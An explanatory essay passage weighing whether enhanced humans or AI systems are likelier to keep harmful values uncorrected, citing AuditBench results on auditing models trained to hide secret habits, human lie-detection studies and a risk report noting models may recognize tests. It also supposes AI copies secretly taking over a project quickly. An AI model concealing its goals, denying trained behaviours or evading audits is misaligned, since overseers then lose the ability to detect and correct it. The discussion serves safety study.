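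*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such investigations succeed. The researchers trained 56 versions of a language model to have a secret habit, such as flattering users or favoring a particular country, and then not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its secret. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations that used only ordinary conversation. The best extra tool, which gave the model many unfinished texts to complete, raised this to 58%. Tools for reading or changing the model's internal activity helped less, and one meant to make models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

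The investigator was a small model, so a stronger investigator might do better. But researchers had planted the secrets, and in models much less capable than today's best. A cleverer model with a reason to hide something could be much harder to investigate.

It is also hard to tell when a person is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Developers therefore have better tools for examining an AI system than anyone has for examining a stranger, though the tools for AI miss a lot.

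### Fewer people, working slowly

The critics' argument is strongest against mass production. At $100,000 a child, roughly what IVF and surrogacy cost now, a trillion dollars would pay for 10 million enhanced children. If millions of them grew up with IQs in the 300s, everyone else would soon depend on their decisions and have little hope of checking them.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose something smaller. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call their proposal "modest" and describe a "crack team", though they also want a "large number of upgraded researchers" and don't say how large. A project with a few hundred researchers could check each of them far more thoroughly than a country could check millions. But Benson-Tilsen wants enhancement to be open to everyone, which would eventually bring his plan closer to the one the critics fear.

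A smaller team also doesn't make its members easier to understand. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists the possibility that society would be worse at noticing when extremely intelligent people are mistaken or lying, and less able to punish them for bad behavior.

Enhanced humans' families would have years to get to know them. A child is awake for about 90,000 hours before she turns 18, and her parents see how she behaves when she is tired, jealous or losing a game. The people in the lie-detection studies mostly had a few minutes with a stranger. Early childhood is especially informative because a three-year-old hasn't yet learned what she would need to hide. Language models, by contrast, learn from a great deal of writing about AI, including discussions of how people test it. Childhood is much less informative about what someone would do with great power, because young children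 don't have any.

A person is also slow and can't be copied. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. The model also has an optional mode that produces text up to 2.5 times faster. If secretly taking over a project required 1,000 hours of work, a researcher who could spare 20 hours a week would need nearly a year, and her colleagues would have that long to notice. If the work divided up neatly, 100 copies of an AI system working at her pace could finish in ten hours. Brain emulations would lack this safeguard, because anyone who had one could copy it and speed it up.

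### Does the starting point matter more?

Byrnes thinks people turn out well mostly because of innate drives, rather than because somebody checks and corrects them, as the critics assume. Parents can ruin a child through starvation, isolation or lead poisoning, but he thinks crediting them with her kindness is almost as absurd as crediting them with her four-chambered heart. If he is right, our lack of tools for repairing human values matters less, because ordinary decency never depended on such tools.

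Byrnes guesses that the drives behind compassion would take only a few hundred lines to describe as a computer program, but nobody knows what those lines are, so developers can't install them. Instead, developers reward AI systems for doing what adults prefer. Adults' preferences differ from their inborn drives. An adult's sense of humor, for example, is very different from whatever inborn reflex first made her laugh.

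The chance that harmful values remain is the chance that they arise multiplied by the chance that nobody corrects them if they do. A better start can therefore make up for worse tools for correction, and vice versa. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Harmful values arise | Nobody corrects them | Harmful values remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced human | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| AI system, moderate tools | 40% | 20% | 8% |
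| AI system, excellent tools | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Enhanced human, stricter standard | 30% | 80% | 24% |

In the first two rows, the human is safer, even though harmful values are four times as likely to go uncorrected in her, because the AI system is eight times as likely to develop them. Its developers would have to miss fewer than 10% of cases for it to be safer than she is. In the third row they miss only 5%, so the AI system is safer. Even if nobody could ever correct the human, her risk would be no higher than her 5% chance of developing harmful values.

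The last row depends on what counts as harmful. Only about 1% of people are psychopaths by the strictest measure, but a much larger share might abuse power that nobody could take away from them. If everyone in that larger group counts as harmful, the human does worse than either AI system. But an AI system would have to meet the same standard, and its 40% might rise too.

The result also depends on how many people it takes to cause a disaster. A team of 100 enhanced researchers with a 4% risk each would almost certainly include someone with harmful values. If one person could cause a disaster alone, even the AI system with an 8% risk would be much safer than the team. If it took ten people, the team's risk would be only about 0.7%, provided their values are independent. Requiring ten copies of an AI system wouldn't lower the risk in this way, since all the copies would have the same values.

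Some failures would also be worse than others. A selfish human ruler would probably still want other people around, while an AI system that cared nothing for people might let them all die. Some opponents of enhancement fear cruelty more than extinction, because a sadist with a superintelligence could keep people alive to suffer. Others reply that people don't seem to become more sadistic as they become more intelligent.

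Nobody has measured either quantity in enhanced humans, because there are none to study. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's AI models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. One part of the evidence, from deliberately adversarial training, supports only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also notes that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from the newest model is low, but describes such ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes".

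The chance that a harmful value goes uncorrected is especially hard to measure because undetected flaws go unrecorded. Experiments with planted flaws give a rough estimate, though finding a flaw doesn't guarantee removing it. Developers could improve that estimate within months by planting flaws in more capable models and having independent teams try to find and remove them. The first useful figures for enhanced humans would take about 20 years to collect.
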